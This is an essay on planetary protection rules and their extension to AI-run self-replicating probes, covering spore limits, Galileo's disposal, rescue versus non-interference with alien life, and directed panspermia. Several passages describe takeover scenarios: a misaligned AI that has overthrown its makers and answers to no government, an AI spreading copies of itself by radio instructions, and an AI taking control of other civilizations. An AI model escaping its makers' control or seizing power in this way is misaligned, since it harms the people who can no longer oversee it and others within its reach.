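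The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, turns Article IX into detailed guidelines. COSPAR (2026) describes its policy as voluntary and not legally binding, so it has force only where space agencies write it into their own rules. Missions fall into five categories, depending on where they go and what they do there.

| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
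| I | Any mission to a place of little interest for the origin of life, such as Mercury | Basic documents |
| II | Missions to places of interest that Earth life is very unlikely to contaminate, such as Venus, the Moon and comets | Fuller documents, sometimes a list of organic materials aboard |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and most icy worlds | Clean rooms, limits on accidental impact, sometimes removal of microbes |
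| IV | Landers on the same bodies | Microbe counts, cleaning, sometimes partial sterilization |
| V | Missions that bring samples back | Strict containment if the source might have life |

### How a mission complies

Engineers cannot count every microbe on a spacecraft, so they count hardy ones that they call spores. They swab the hardware, heat the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes and see what grows in a dish over three days. A Mars lander may carry up to 500,000 spores in total, with at most 300,000 on its surfaces and an average of at most 300 per square metre there. If the lander will look for living organisms, or enter a "special region" where Earth microbes might grow, the surface limit drops to 30, at least for the parts that touch the samples or the region. Engineers estimate this lower figure from an earlier count and the known effect of the sterilization, rather than counting it directly.

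The Israeli science site Hayadan described in October 2026 how NASA prepared its Perseverance rover. Workers in clean rooms used sterile wipes and alcohol, heated suitable parts to between 110 and 200°C, and treated some others with hydrogen peroxide vapour. Hayadan also reported a European Space Agency estimate that planetary protection makes up as much as 5% of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover on Mars, compared with less than 1% for an earlier orbiter.

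The spore limits stand in for a probability. A simple version of the calculation is

$$P \approx N s r g$$

where $N$ is the number of microbes at launch, $s$ the fraction that survive the trip, $r$ the fraction that then escape from the craft, and $g$ the chance that an escaped microbe reaches a place where it can multiply and does so. Suppose 300,000 microbes leave Earth, a tenth survive and one in a hundred of those escapes. That puts 300 live microbes on the ground. To keep $P$ below one in 10,000, $g$ has to be below about one in three million. On most of the Martian surface, which is cold, dry and bathed in ultraviolet light, that is plausible. In a warm ocean it would not be.

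COSPAR's 2026 policy has a separate rule for icy worlds, which it defines as round bodies with an outer layer mostly of water ice. A mission must show that its chance of putting a live Earth organism anywhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years is below one in 10,000. The policy treats −28°C as the lower limit for the growth of Earth life. Where COSPAR gives no specific figure, its general limit is one in 1,000. Planners assume that an icy world needs protection unless they can show that it doesn't. They can probably show this for Jupiter's moon Ganymede, because one analysis found that material from a crash would take at least 7,000 years to sink to warm enough ice. COSPAR expects this to be very difficult to show for Europa and Enceladus, where water may lie close to the surface.

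### The changes of 2025 and 2026

COSPAR approved the icy-worlds rule in November 2025 and published it in January 2026. The previous policy dealt specifically with Europa and Enceladus and used the presence of water, rather than temperature, as its indicator of risk.

The rules for Mars are also changing, and faster. On September 29, 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, ordered the agency to replace detailed cleaning rules with models of how microbes escape, travel and survive. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the order. The order immediately restored an older limit of one in 10,000 per mission and asked for recommendations by December. Missions searching for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman also wants to "further reduce this threshold", which should mean a stricter limit but seems at odds with the order's purpose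 of helping NASA explore faster.

COSPAR's planetary protection panel endorsed a similar option for Mars on the same day (Cowing, 2026, *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*). A mission could follow the spore limits or show by modelling that its risk over 50 years is no more than one in 10,000. The change still needed approval from COSPAR's governing bureau.

There are good scientific reasons for modelling. The US National Academies complained in 2021 that NASA relied mainly on spore counts before launch, which can miss organisms adapted to extreme conditions and don't account for microbes that die after landing. But a model can make a dirty spacecraft look safe if someone guesses $g$ too low, and nobody has measured $g$ on Mars.

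### How Galileo ended

The Galileo spacecraft began orbiting Jupiter in 1995, and its measurements convinced most scientists that Europa has a salty ocean under its ice. By 2000 it was low on fuel, and Jupiter's radiation had given its electronics about three times the dose they were built for. Once controllers could no longer steer it, the spacecraft might eventually hit Europa. Officials feared that any Earth organisms still alive aboard could contaminate the moon, as NNBW's *Science panel supports eventual suicide for Galileo spacecraft* reported at the time.

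NASA's planetary protection officer, John Rummel, asked outside scientists to compare ways of disposing of the Galileo spacecraft. Controllers could leave it adrift, crash it into Jupiter or crash it into the volcanic moon Io. SpaceWar explained that either crash was acceptable on biological grounds and that Jupiter was easier to hit. In its reply of June 28, 2000, *Scientific Assessment of Options for the Disposal of the Galileo Spacecraft*, the Space Studies Board committee agreed with NASA's preference for Jupiter.

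Galileo kept working for three more years. It flew past the small moon Amalthea in November 2002, swung out more than 26 million kilometres from Jupiter and fell back. On September 21, 2003, it entered Jupiter's atmosphere just south of the equator at about 48 kilometres per second, according to *Galileo spacecraft crashes into Jupiter* (Bond, 2003). By then it had absorbed more than four times the radiation dose it was designed to withstand and had almost no fuel.

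In 2003, NASA destroyed Galileo, a working spacecraft, to avoid contaminating an ocean on Europa that might be lifeless. The craft had finished its main work and would soon have been useless anyway, so the case shows only that people will make a small sacrifice for possible alien life. Protecting Europa also depended on humans being able to change their minds after launch. Galileo left Earth in 1989, before it had gathered the evidence for the ocean, and controllers could still redirect it 14 years later.

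### Whom the rules serve

Earth organisms in Europa's ocean would have spoiled the search for native life. That gave NASA enough reason to keep them out, without having to decide whether any microbes there mattered for their own sake.

The stated aims of COSPAR's policy are to keep missions from compromising the study of how life and its chemistry began, and to keep returning spacecraft from endangering Earth. These aims go back to the late 1950s, when scientists worried that careless exploration would ruin their investigations, according to a review by the US research institute IDA. An early committee thought spacecraft sent to Mars would need to be sterile only until humans could go and study the planet.

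A duty to the organisms themselves would produce different rules. It wouldn't expire, whereas COSPAR's protection period for Mars lasts 50 years from each launch and the one for icy worlds ends around the year 3000. It would also apply equally to all landers. Outside the special regions, a lander looking for life may carry only 30 spores on its surface, while one that studies rocks may carry 300,000, although the second is at least as dangerous to a Martian microbe. And if a returned sample contained living Martian organisms, COSPAR's guidelines would keep it in containment unless somebody sterilised it, which is sensible for protecting Earth but treats killing the organisms as a safety measure.

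Current reviews have the same focus. NASA's new advisory team on Mars contamination includes specialists in microbes, the atmosphere, genomics, probability and law, but *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists no experts in ethics. *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface* (Cowing, 2026) reported in November on a study that found that spores blown off a lander are unlikely to contaminate later samples. This reassures the scientists who will collect the samples, but it doesn't directly show whether the spores could harm any life on Mars.

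In 2010, COSPAR held a workshop at Princeton on whether planetary protection should rest on an ethical framework broader than the needs of science. The participants wanted to keep the existing policy for science and called for more work on environmental stewardship in space. As of 2026, the policy still has only its two objectives.

### Should microbes hold back settlement?

The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the best-known answer in his 1980 book *Cosmos*. He wrote that if Mars has life, it "belongs to the Martians, even if the Martians are only microbes", and humans should leave it alone. Cockell's case for the worth of microbes, described earlier, supports a similar rule. Tavares and colleagues want mission planners to take the moral claims of microbes into account.

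In 2009, the planetary scientist Christopher McKay proposed that people explore Mars reversibly until they know whether it has life, for example by leaving contamination only where they could later remove or kill it. If Mars had life with a separate origin from ours, he would consider warming the planet so that the native life could spread. COSPAR's rules would not help that life spread, and they might not stop settlers from preventing its spread once the protection period ended.

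Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who campaigns for settling Mars, disagrees. In a debate with McKay published in 2002, he argued that native Martian bacteria should not take precedence over human exploration. In *The Case for Mars* (1996), he called failing to *terraform* the planet, or make it habitable for Earth life, a betrayal of humanity's responsibility to life. So for Zubrin, concern for life is a reason to settle Mars, because settlers would bring forests and people to a planet that has at most microbes.

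He and other critics point out that asteroid impacts have been throwing rocks from Earth to Mars for billions of years. The astrobiologists Alberto Fairén and Dirk Schulze-Makuch argued in 2013 that Earth microbes able to live on Mars have therefore probably arrived already, while those unable to live there pose no danger. This is a serious argument against spending heavily on cleaning Mars landers, though no one yet knows whether any microbe has survived the natural trip. A spacecraft could also bring species that never made it, or deliver microbes to a wet place that meteorites missed.

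The planetary scientist Richard Greenberg suggested that a mission does no harm if it is much less likely to contaminate a world than nature is. This standard leaves some room for missions to Mars, because meteorites from Earth land there fairly often on geological timescales. Hardly any would ever reach a planet around another star, so a probe to the ocean world would have to be almost perfectly clean.

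Zubrin's main argument is also weaker farther from Earth. On Mars, settlers and native microbes would have to share one planet, and no other planet nearby is as suitable for people. A probe that needs metal could mine lifeless asteroids instead. And if a misaligned AI sent the probe, no forests or people would follow to make up for the loss of native life.

### From one mission to ten billion worlds

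The Outer Space Treaty binds states. A company's AI would fall under the supervision of the company's government, and under Article VIII a state keeps control of any craft on its register, however far it goes. This control probably does not extend to a copy that another copy built from asteroid metal a thousand light-years away. An AI that had overthrown its makers would answer to no government. Even where the treaty applied, its liability rules cover only damage to other member states and their people, so the inhabitants of the ocean world would have no claim.

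COSPAR's policy covers contamination by organisms and organic chemicals within the Solar System, so it contains no rule against consuming a world. If an AI sent perfectly sterile machines to take Mars apart for its metal, they would meet every numerical limit while destroying the planet and any life there. This would clearly defeat the policy's aim of protecting science. Self-replicating probes might be very clean, because few spores would survive thousands of years in space, and copies made from smelted asteroid metal would carry no Earth microbes unless the AI deliberately brought some.

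Human review does not scale either. NASA's rule for robotic missions, *NPR 8715.24*, has the planetary protection officer, the project manager and others share responsibility for each mission, from its first categorization to a report before launch. The Galileo committee took about three months. At that rate, a committee reviewing ten billion worlds one at a time would need 2.5 billion years.

A risk that is acceptable for one mission can also be unacceptable for an expansion. If each of ten billion worlds has a one-in-10,000 chance of contamination, the expected number of contaminated worlds is

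$$10^{10} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{6}.$$

If one in a thousand of the ten billion worlds had life, about a thousand of the million contaminated worlds would have it. Earth microbes might not wipe out the native life, which would be better adapted to its own planet, but nobody could undo the contamination.

Isaacman wrote that COSPAR based its one-in-10,000 limit simply on how well dry heat could sterilise hardware in the 1960s. In that decade, Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman instead assumed about 60 landings before scientists understood Mars, and calculated how low the risk from each must be to leave a 99.9% chance of keeping the planet clean throughout. The same reasoning for ten billion worlds gives a limit of about one in ten trillion per world, which no engineer could demonstrate by testing.

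The risk of contamination also grows with time. A chance of one in 10,000 over 50 years is one in 500,000 per year. At that constant rate, a factory that stayed near a world for a million years would have a $1-e^{-2}$, or about 86%, chance of contaminating it.

For an AI that mines planets, the more important error would be mistaking a living world for a dead one. Using the earlier figures for a universe where life is common, an AI whose survey missed life on one in 10,000 living worlds would mine 1.3 million of them, including 1,300 with animals.

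These figures are averages. If all the contamination risk came from a flaw that every probe shared, like the software errors described earlier, the expected number of contaminations would still be a million, but the most likely number would be zero and the worst would be ten billion. Designers could reduce a shared risk by testing the first probes on a few worlds and waiting for the results before letting them copy themselves. Independent accidents would be harder to prevent, because a successful test on one world would do little to stop a different accident on the next.

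## Rescue or non-interference

An AI could follow a much stricter version of the planetary protection rules and still face a moral choice about whether to help alien life. Its probes might arrive sterile, mine only lifeless asteroids and keep away from the inhabited planet nearby, but still be able to turn aside a comet, cure a disease or stop a civilization from making a fatal mistake. The designers would have to decide which of these, if any, an AI should do uninvited.

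### The duty to rescue

The best-known argument for helping strangers is about people on Earth. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written while nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food and shelter, Singer (1972) argued that we ought to prevent something bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. A weaker version requires us to help only when the harm is very bad and helping would sacrifice nothing morally significant. For example, someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes.

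Neither version makes an exception for distance, or for cases where other people could help but don't. If suffering is bad whoever feels it, species makes no difference either. An AI orbiting another star could therefore have a duty to help the inhabitants, and might be the only one able to do so.

Three cases show how far this duty might go:

- An asteroid will hit a planet in a hundred years. The planet has cities, but nobody there has a telescope good enough to see the danger.
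- The animals of the ocean world starve, fall ill and eat one another, and no species there can reason about its situation.
- A civilization is about to build a superintelligence that it will not be able to control.

The asteroid is the easiest to deal with. One ten kilometres wide weighs about $10^{15}$ kilograms. Changing its speed by one millimetre per second a century before impact would shift it by roughly 9,000 kilometres, enough to miss a planet the size of Earth. A probe could do this by throwing a hundred-thousandth of the asteroid's rock into space at 100 metres per second. That takes about as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in ten hours.

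Singer accepted that we may be better at judging what people nearby need than what distant people need. He thought fast communication and expert observers had removed this reason for not helping people in Bengal, but the reason is much stronger when the strangers are aliens. His principle also doesn't require anyone to do something "wrong in itself", so the duty to rescue may not apply if interfering with a civilization wrongs it.

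### Reasons to stay out

The most famous rule of non-interference is the Prime Directive from *Star Trek*, which forbids crews to interfere with the development of alien societies. In the version quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012), crews may not break the rule even to save their own lives, but may act to undo an earlier violation. Michaud points out in *The Prime Directive* (2015) that the crews often broke the rule to prevent tragedies, while the strictest reading allowed a whole civilization to die. Some writers also defend such a rule outside fiction.

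*Self-determination* is a society's ability to run its own affairs. It matters even when outsiders would make better decisions, just as an adult may refuse good medical advice. *Pseudo-Ethics of a Bracewell Lurker* (2026), an essay about a hidden probe that watches a civilization, argues that influence violates self-determination only when it involves compulsion, since cultures have always influenced one another. The Arabs translated Greek science and the Chinese took up Buddhism without losing their independence. The essay adds that a civilization could always refuse to talk to the probe.

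This reply works well for contact between societies of similar power. It is weaker for a superintelligence, which might be able to persuade its listeners of almost anything. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* argues that contact with a much more advanced civilization would probably go however that civilization wanted. Approval afterward is also poor evidence, because people whose values a visitor has changed may be grateful for the change.

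Visitors may also not know what would help, or may make the inhabitants dependent on them. A civilization that received every answer from an AI might stop doing science, and could be helpless if the AI left. Even a good intervention could permanently destroy something that developed independently. Ćirković similarly argues that colonists who kept native species alive in isolated reserves would still have destroyed the biosphere those species belonged to.

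The last reason is the record of intervention on Earth. In the 1980s, for example, diseases killed about half of Peru's Nahua people after loggers reached them. A sterile probe would not cause such an epidemic. The essay on the hidden probe attributes most of the other historical harms to conquest and competition for resources, but conquerors often said they were helping, and some believed it.

The table applies each reason to the three cases.

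| Reason to stay out | Asteroid | Suffering animals | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Weak, since nobody chose the impact | Weak, since no animal can choose how its world is run | Strong, except where the AI threatens outsiders |
| Ignorance of what helps | Weak, since the physics is simple | Very strong at first | Strong, since the visitor may misjudge the danger |
| Dependence | Weak if rescues are rare and secret | Strong if the animals need permanent management | Strong if the civilization needs permanent supervision |
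| Irreversible loss | Favours rescue | Strong for any large change | Present either way |
| Record on Earth | Hardly relevant | Mixed | Very relevant |

### Asteroids and evolution

If a civilization is in the asteroid's path, there is hardly any reason to stay out. Non-interference is supposed to protect the civilization's independent culture, which the impact would destroy. The inhabitants can learn to defend themselves only if they survive, so their need to learn is not a good reason to let the asteroid hit.

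The case is harder on a planet without reasoning beings. The asteroid that hit Earth 66 million years ago killed most of the dinosaurs and made room for mammals to spread. A visitor who deflected it would have saved a huge number of animals from burning or starving, and would probably have prevented humans from evolving. Concern for the animals then alive favoured deflection, while respect for the natural course of evolution favoured leaving the asteroid alone. If a comet were about to sterilise the ocean world, both would favour deflection, because the impact would end evolution there.

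### A civilization about to build a dangerous AI

Here the danger comes from the inhabitants' own decision, so preventing it means overruling them. The visitor could also be wrong about the danger. If Soares is right that about a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI, and the visitor cannot tell which ones will, for every civilization it saves by taking control, it will conquer about two that would have survived on their own. That would be very hard to justify, and sending all three a warning would be much easier to defend.

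A civilization's right to run its own affairs does not include a right to endanger others, and an expansionist AI it built would threaten every inhabited world within reach. A visitor would therefore have a stronger case for stopping the AI's probes than for controlling the civilization. It could wait among the outer asteroids and destroy any self-replicating probe that tried to leave. This would protect other worlds without overruling the civilization's decisions at home, but it would not help the civilization's people if the AI had turned on them. The blockade would work only if the visitor stayed stronger than the AI.

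The visiting AI also has an interest in the outcome, since a new superintelligence would be a rival. Colonial powers often took over countries on the pretext of protecting them. A civilization warned by an alien AI might reasonably suspect that the AI wanted to keep its monopoly. The visitor could make the warning more credible by explaining the technical problem in a way the inhabitants could check.

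### Suffering in a biosphere without reasoning beings

Self-determination is a reason not to interfere with civilizations, because their members can discuss how to live and change their institutions. The ocean animals can avoid a predator or choose a place to feed, but they can't decide whether their world should contain parasites. Some philosophers still attribute a kind of sovereignty to communities of wild animals. That view fits a healthy adult animal that manages its own life better than a visitor could, but it hardly fits one that starves on the day it hatches.

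Such deaths may be very common. If a pair of animals has 10,000 young and the population stays the same size, on average only two survive to replace their parents. Even if just 1% of the others live long enough to feel anything, about a hundred could suffer as they die. According to Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?*, evolution favors reproduction over wellbeing, so suffering is part of how populations regulate themselves. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a draft paper, adds that pain is useful in evolution because it steers animals away from danger, and cites evidence that punishment generally guides behavior better than reward.

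These arguments depend on natural selection, so they should hold to some extent on other planets. The amount of suffering could be very different, though, if alien animals have few young and care for them well. Biologists also disagree about whether suffering outweighs pleasure even on Earth, where they can study the animals directly.

The philosopher David Pearce thinks concern for wild animals should extend beyond Earth. His *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions* (2025) starts from the Transhumanist Declaration, which calls for the wellbeing of all sentient creatures. On this view, an AI that found creatures suffering on an ocean world and did nothing would be like someone who walked past a child drowning in a pond.

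The main criticism is that nobody knows how to help. Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild animal suffering is intractable*, agree that suffering is a reason to act but argue that ecosystems are so complex that we have no reason to expect an intervention to reduce suffering rather than increase it. They examine two gene-editing proposals and conclude that biologists first need models that predict the effects on biodiversity, ecosystems and the animals' wellbeing. They also point out that even supporters of intervention would act only if they were confident that it would not make things worse.

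Suppose a parasite kills half the young of one species on the ocean world, and a probe eliminates it. More young survive, the population grows, and many animals then starve. The probe could reduce the number of eggs to prevent this, but then the predators that eat the young would go hungry. If the AI kept correcting the effects of each intervention, it could end up managing the whole ocean forever.

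Even so, smaller interventions can work. Faunalytics gives the example of vaccinating wild animals against rabies. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) answers Delon and Purves with a precautionary approach meant to reconcile a duty to reduce suffering with the risk of making things worse. Precaution does not always favour waiting, because the animals go on suffering while the visitor studies them.

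The argument from ignorance is also weaker when applied to a superintelligence than to present-day humans. An AI could watch the ocean for ten thousand years, build the models that Delon and Purves ask for, and then test a change in one isolated lake. Simulations would be quicker, but very detailed ones might contain minds that suffer. Reducing Suffering's *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* raises the same concern about virtual worlds containing wild animals.

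One argument for intervention on Earth does not apply to a probe that has just arrived. National High School Ethics Bowl's *Suffering in the Wild* reports that some people want humans to improve their overall effect on wild animals because humans already affect them so much through climate change and habitat destruction. The probe has not affected the ocean animals. The philosopher Clare Palmer, who defends leaving wild animals alone, thinks people have special duties to animals they have harmed or made dependent. On her view, the probe would owe the ocean animals much less than humans owe to wildlife whose habitat they have destroyed.

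The encyclopedia article *Wild animal suffering* reports that other critics compare large-scale intervention to colonial rule. The comparison is imperfect, because colonial governments overruled people who could object and say what they wanted instead. It is still a useful warning about overconfident rulers, especially when their subjects cannot complain.

An AI that cared only about reducing suffering would be more dangerous than one that managed the ocean badly, because it might conclude that the surest way to end suffering was to kill everything in the ocean. Some people think any serious concern about wild animals leads to this conclusion. The draft paper calls this the "logger argument", after the idea that cutting down a forest could be good for the animals that would otherwise have lived there. It replies that a person can think it wrong to have a child and abandon it without wanting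 to kill orphans. Most animals try to avoid death, and killing them differs morally from not creating them. Designers who wanted an AI to reduce suffering would have to make sure it understood this difference.

### Rules between rescue and silence

Designers could compromise between managing every inhabited world and ignoring them all by having the AI rescue civilizations secretly, and only from natural disasters. If a probe nudged an asteroid off course a century before impact, the inhabitants would never know they had been helped, so they could not come to rely on rescue. Limiting rescue to natural disasters also avoids interfering with their own decisions.

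Some natural disasters are harder to prevent in secret. To stop a plague, the probe might have to release a treatment into billions of bodies without anyone's consent. A famine could be partly natural and partly caused by bad government. A narrower rule would allow secret help only when the AI can prevent the disaster from outside the planet and is highly confident of the result. It would cover asteroids and perhaps some dangerous changes in a star, but not much else.

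The AI could also help only on request. But the inhabitants can't ask for help from something they don't know about, and the AI would change their society just by introducing itself. The essay on the hidden probe recommends long observation, followed by an offer to communicate that the civilization can refuse. If the inhabitants give conflicting answers, the probe should wait until they agree, though an asteroid might hit before then.

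Peru's government faced a smaller version of this problem with an isolated Amazonian people. Its policy was to leave them alone, but tour operators were selling "human safaris" to see them. Michaud recounts that some members of the group came to the river seeking goods, while others shot arrows at outsiders, and a raid on a village killed two people. The government decided to make contact only if the isolated people seemed willing to talk, but nobody could find out what they wanted without approaching them. Two anthropologists thought well-planned contact could be quite safe, while another group called that idea dangerous and misleading.

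The AI could also limit what it gives. *Counting on Beauty* (2008) imagines a galactic quarantine in which advanced civilizations withhold most of their science and technology from young ones, for fear of giving them the means to destroy themselves. The advanced civilizations still try to help the young ones develop their own potential. A visitor might explain how to prevent a disease but not how to edit genes. This is sensible, but withholding knowledge can also cause deaths. The essay on the hidden probe suggests that a civilization might regard a probe as hostile if it later learned that the probe could easily have prevented a disaster and had not.

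Observation should come first in nearly every case, since an AI can't know what would help until it understands whom it has found. In the asteroid case, the AI has a hundred years to observe. The ocean animals face no deadline, but more of them die with every year of delay, so the AI would need some point at which to stop studying and decide. Observation also has to be harmless and hard to detect, which favours instruments on an airless moon over a base on the planet.

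### What a galactic zoo would require

The *zoo hypothesis*, which the astronomer John Ball published in 1973, supposes that aliens know about Earth and hide from us so that we can develop naturally. No evidence supports it, but it describes a fairly complete non-interference policy. The watchers stay hidden, keep others away, and consider contact acceptable once the watched civilization reaches some milestone. The essay on the hidden probe suggests that this milestone could be launching interstellar probes or beginning to search for aliens, since there is little point in hiding after that.

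As with a promise not to expand, one defector is enough to break this policy. Suppose that ten civilizations agree to leave Earth alone, and in any million years each has a 1% chance that some group within it makes contact anyway. The chance that nobody does so in 100 million years is

$$0.99^{10 \times 100} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the first civilization to spread across the galaxy could impose its rule on all the later ones, or that every civilization wise enough to survive might reach the same ethics. The astronomer Duncan Forgan doubts that one such club could cover the galaxy, since news and culture travel so slowly, and thinks that several separate cliques are more likely.

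Separate civilizations would have to negotiate an agreement, but an AI whose probes all ran the same software would start with one. It would still have to keep its copies obedient for millions of years, and it would need guards, much like Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes, to turn other visitors away from protected worlds.

### Whether to seed lifeless worlds

A well-meaning AI might also decide to bring life to a lifeless planet. *Directed panspermia* means sending microbes to other worlds so that they can evolve there. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) sets out the case for it. Earth will be habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small stars will shine for trillions. If life is valuable in itself and rare in our galaxy, and humanity might die out before spreading it, then humanity seems to have a duty to spread life while it still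 can.

Sivula supports the claim that life has value in itself with a thought experiment. The last person on Earth knows that all other life will die out painlessly after her death, and that she could save some of it with a fair amount of effort. Most people think it would be wrong for her not to try, although no human would be left to benefit. This shows that many people value life for its own sake, but they may be picturing forests and birds rather than bacteria on a bare rock. Sivula also accepts the serious objections that the microbes could harm native life and that their descendants could suffer.

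The physicist Claudius Gros has tried to meet the objection about native life by proposing Genesis missions that would take microbes to habitable but lifeless planets. The best targets may be planets of small stars where oxygen built up early and prevented life from starting. In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), Gros proposes that a probe abandon its mission if it detects any life from orbit, and that the whole planetary system be off limits if it finds complex life. This test would miss microbes deep underground. He also argues that if billions of planets have only simple cells, giving complex life a start on a few would leave evolution on the rest undisturbed. That is true of a few missions, but an AI with self-replicating probes could seed all the planets.

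As a different precaution, Makukov and shCherbak (2014), in *Space ethics to test directed panspermia*, suggest sending microbes to newborn planets or star-forming gas clouds, where life would not have had time to begin. They also think it would be wrong to leave any intelligent descendants of the microbes ignorant of their origin. They propose putting a message in the *genetic code*, the rules by which cells translate genes into proteins, because a monument would erode over billions of years, while the code has barely changed in almost four billion. The descendants could read the message only once they had advanced science, so it would not disturb their earlier culture.

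Makukov and shCherbak then use their two requirements to test whether someone seeded Earth. Life appeared here early, as it would have if seeders had chosen a young planet, but Makukov and shCherbak admit it could also have begun quickly without help. They believe Earth's genetic code contains the kind of mathematical pattern a message would need. The pattern is weak evidence of seeding, because anyone who searches enough numerical properties of a code will find striking patterns by chance.

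Suffering is harder to guard against. O'Brien (2021) argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that natural selection would make suffering as common on a seeded planet as it is on Earth. He also thinks that anyone who creates sentient beings has duties to them, and that people who send microbes to another star cannot fulfil those duties. An AI could stay and look after the animals, but it would have to manage an ecosystem in a way that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

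Sandberg and Soryl (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, call for a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. They agree on waiting even though, as Sandberg explains in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, one of them leans toward valuing life as such and the other toward valuing only how living beings feel. Such a moratorium may soon be easy to break, since they think a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores would be enough to seed a planet.

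Waiting means a loss for anyone who values life for its own sake. Centauri Dreams reports an estimate that cosmic expansion carries three galaxies out of reach every year, with about a billion potentially habitable planets. But a thousand-year moratorium would lose less than one in a million of the galaxies that the fastest probes could reach, whereas nobody could recall microbes once they had spread over a planet. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* discusses giving the microbes a "kill switch", but any that lost the switch through mutation would survive and multiply.

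Centauri Dreams also objects that all life involves suffering and that people still choose to live. But people who choose to live are judging their own lives, and most wild animals may have much worse ones. The case for a moratorium requires only serious doubt about whether those lives are good, because life can still be introduced to a lifeless planet later, but introducing it cannot safely be undone.

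### Warning others about an AI from Earth

Humanity has a more direct responsibility if it might release a dangerous AI itself. Like the demolition crew in the first section, it would owe a warning even if it did not know whether anyone was there. This duty does not depend on a general duty to rescue strangers, because humanity would be causing the harm. Even the Prime Directive allows crews to correct harm they have done.

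*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes broadcasting a warning while humans still control their transmitters. A misaligned AI could spread fastest by radioing aliens instructions that, if followed, would produce a copy of it. The warning would advise aliens never to run a program or build a machine from a message sent by Earth until they had somehow verified that no hostile AI controlled the planet. The AI would then have to send ships instead. A ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light would reach the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, about 280,000 years after the warning, which would give aliens there time to prepare.

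The proposed message is also meant to benefit humans. A takeover would be slightly less attractive to an AI that expected aliens to resist it. The message could ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which might give the AI a reason to spare us. These effects are probably tiny, since an AI that doubted the aliens existed would have little reason to care what they had heard.

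Readers of the proposal objected that the warning helps only civilizations that can receive radio but have not yet built a superintelligence or learned to protect themselves from one. For humans this stage may last only a couple of centuries, so very few aliens are likely to be in it when the message arrives. Readers also feared that a warning could give aliens the idea of building an AI, or that a strong signal would reveal Earth to hostile aliens. The proposal's reply is that Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for hundreds of millions of years. However, those signs would not reveal that the planet now has radio transmitters.

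Another reader asked whether such a message could reach Andromeda at all. NASA's planetary radar at Goldstone in California transmits about half a megawatt from a 70-metre dish. By a rough calculation, aliens in Andromeda would need a receiver about 300 kilometres wide, pointed at the right place at the right time, to pick up one bit per second from it. At 50 light-years, a six-metre dish would be enough. But the closer aliens are, the less time the warning gives them to prepare. A ship travelling at 90% of light speed would reach aliens 50 light-years away less than six years after the message.

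Researchers have drafted principles under which a representative international body should decide whether to send messages to aliens, but one supporter of the proposal notes that a private group with its own transmitter could go ahead without approval. If Earth later builds an aligned AI, aliens who received the warning might distrust everything it sends, including offers of help. According to the proposal itself, a warning would achieve far less than not building the dangerous AI. Most of a warning's protection would come from the advice not to run programs from Earth, and the warning could leave out any explanation of how to build an AI.

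## Rules of restraint for self-replicating probes

Other civilizations would have less to fear from Earth if its probes followed rules that kept them away from living worlds. Those rules would have to persist as the probes built their own successors out of rock, far from anyone who could repair them.

### How a probe copies itself

*Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) applies the mathematician John von Neumann's logic of self-replication to spacecraft. A self-replicating machine needs a factory, a set of instructions, a copier and a controller. The controller follows the instructions to build a second machine, then has the copier duplicate them into the new machine's memory. A rule of restraint would be part of those instructions, so a new probe would have the rule only if they were copied correctly.

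*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Robert Freitas with the first quantitative engineering study of an interstellar version, in 1979 and 1980. His probe carried a 450-tonne factory. Ellery's would mine asteroids and print most of its parts. A rule could stop it at any of these steps:

| Step | What the probe does | What a rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Brakes and studies the system with telescopes | Pass by, or wait in a distant orbit |
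| Landing | Settles on an asteroid or moon | Touch only bodies that show no sign of life |
| Mining | Digs up rock and extracts metal | Take a limited amount |
| Building | Prints parts and assembles a new machine | Make tools and instruments but no second factory |
| Copying | Writes its instructions into the new machine | Count the copy and check that the rules arrived intact |
| Launch | Sends the new probe to another star | Wait for another probe's approval |

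A probe that stops before landing has done no damage. Probes could also be controlled at launch, because one that needed a powerful beam to push its sail couldn't leave without the consent of the beam's operator. Ellery thinks such sails are the most feasible near-term way to cross interstellar space.

The technology is at an early stage. Ellery's group has printed a prototype electric motor, combined molten aluminium with silicone plastic, and made a simple set of self-assembling panels. When he wrote, the group had not yet printed the vacuum tubes he wants to use as electronics. He calls self-replicating probes "imminent", but a complete one would have to make every part it needs, including its power supply and mining tools, from materials it found. Marinko (2026) expresses scepticism in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*.

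If the machines work, their numbers grow quickly. Suppose each one makes two copies per generation and keeps working, so the population triples every generation. After 24 generations there are $3^{24}$, or about 282 billion, roughly one for every star in the Milky Way. Ellery gives 424 billion because he adds the populations of all 24 generations. He expects copying to take a few years and the whole expansion to take about a million years, most of it spent travelling at a tenth of light speed.

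### The dispute over building them

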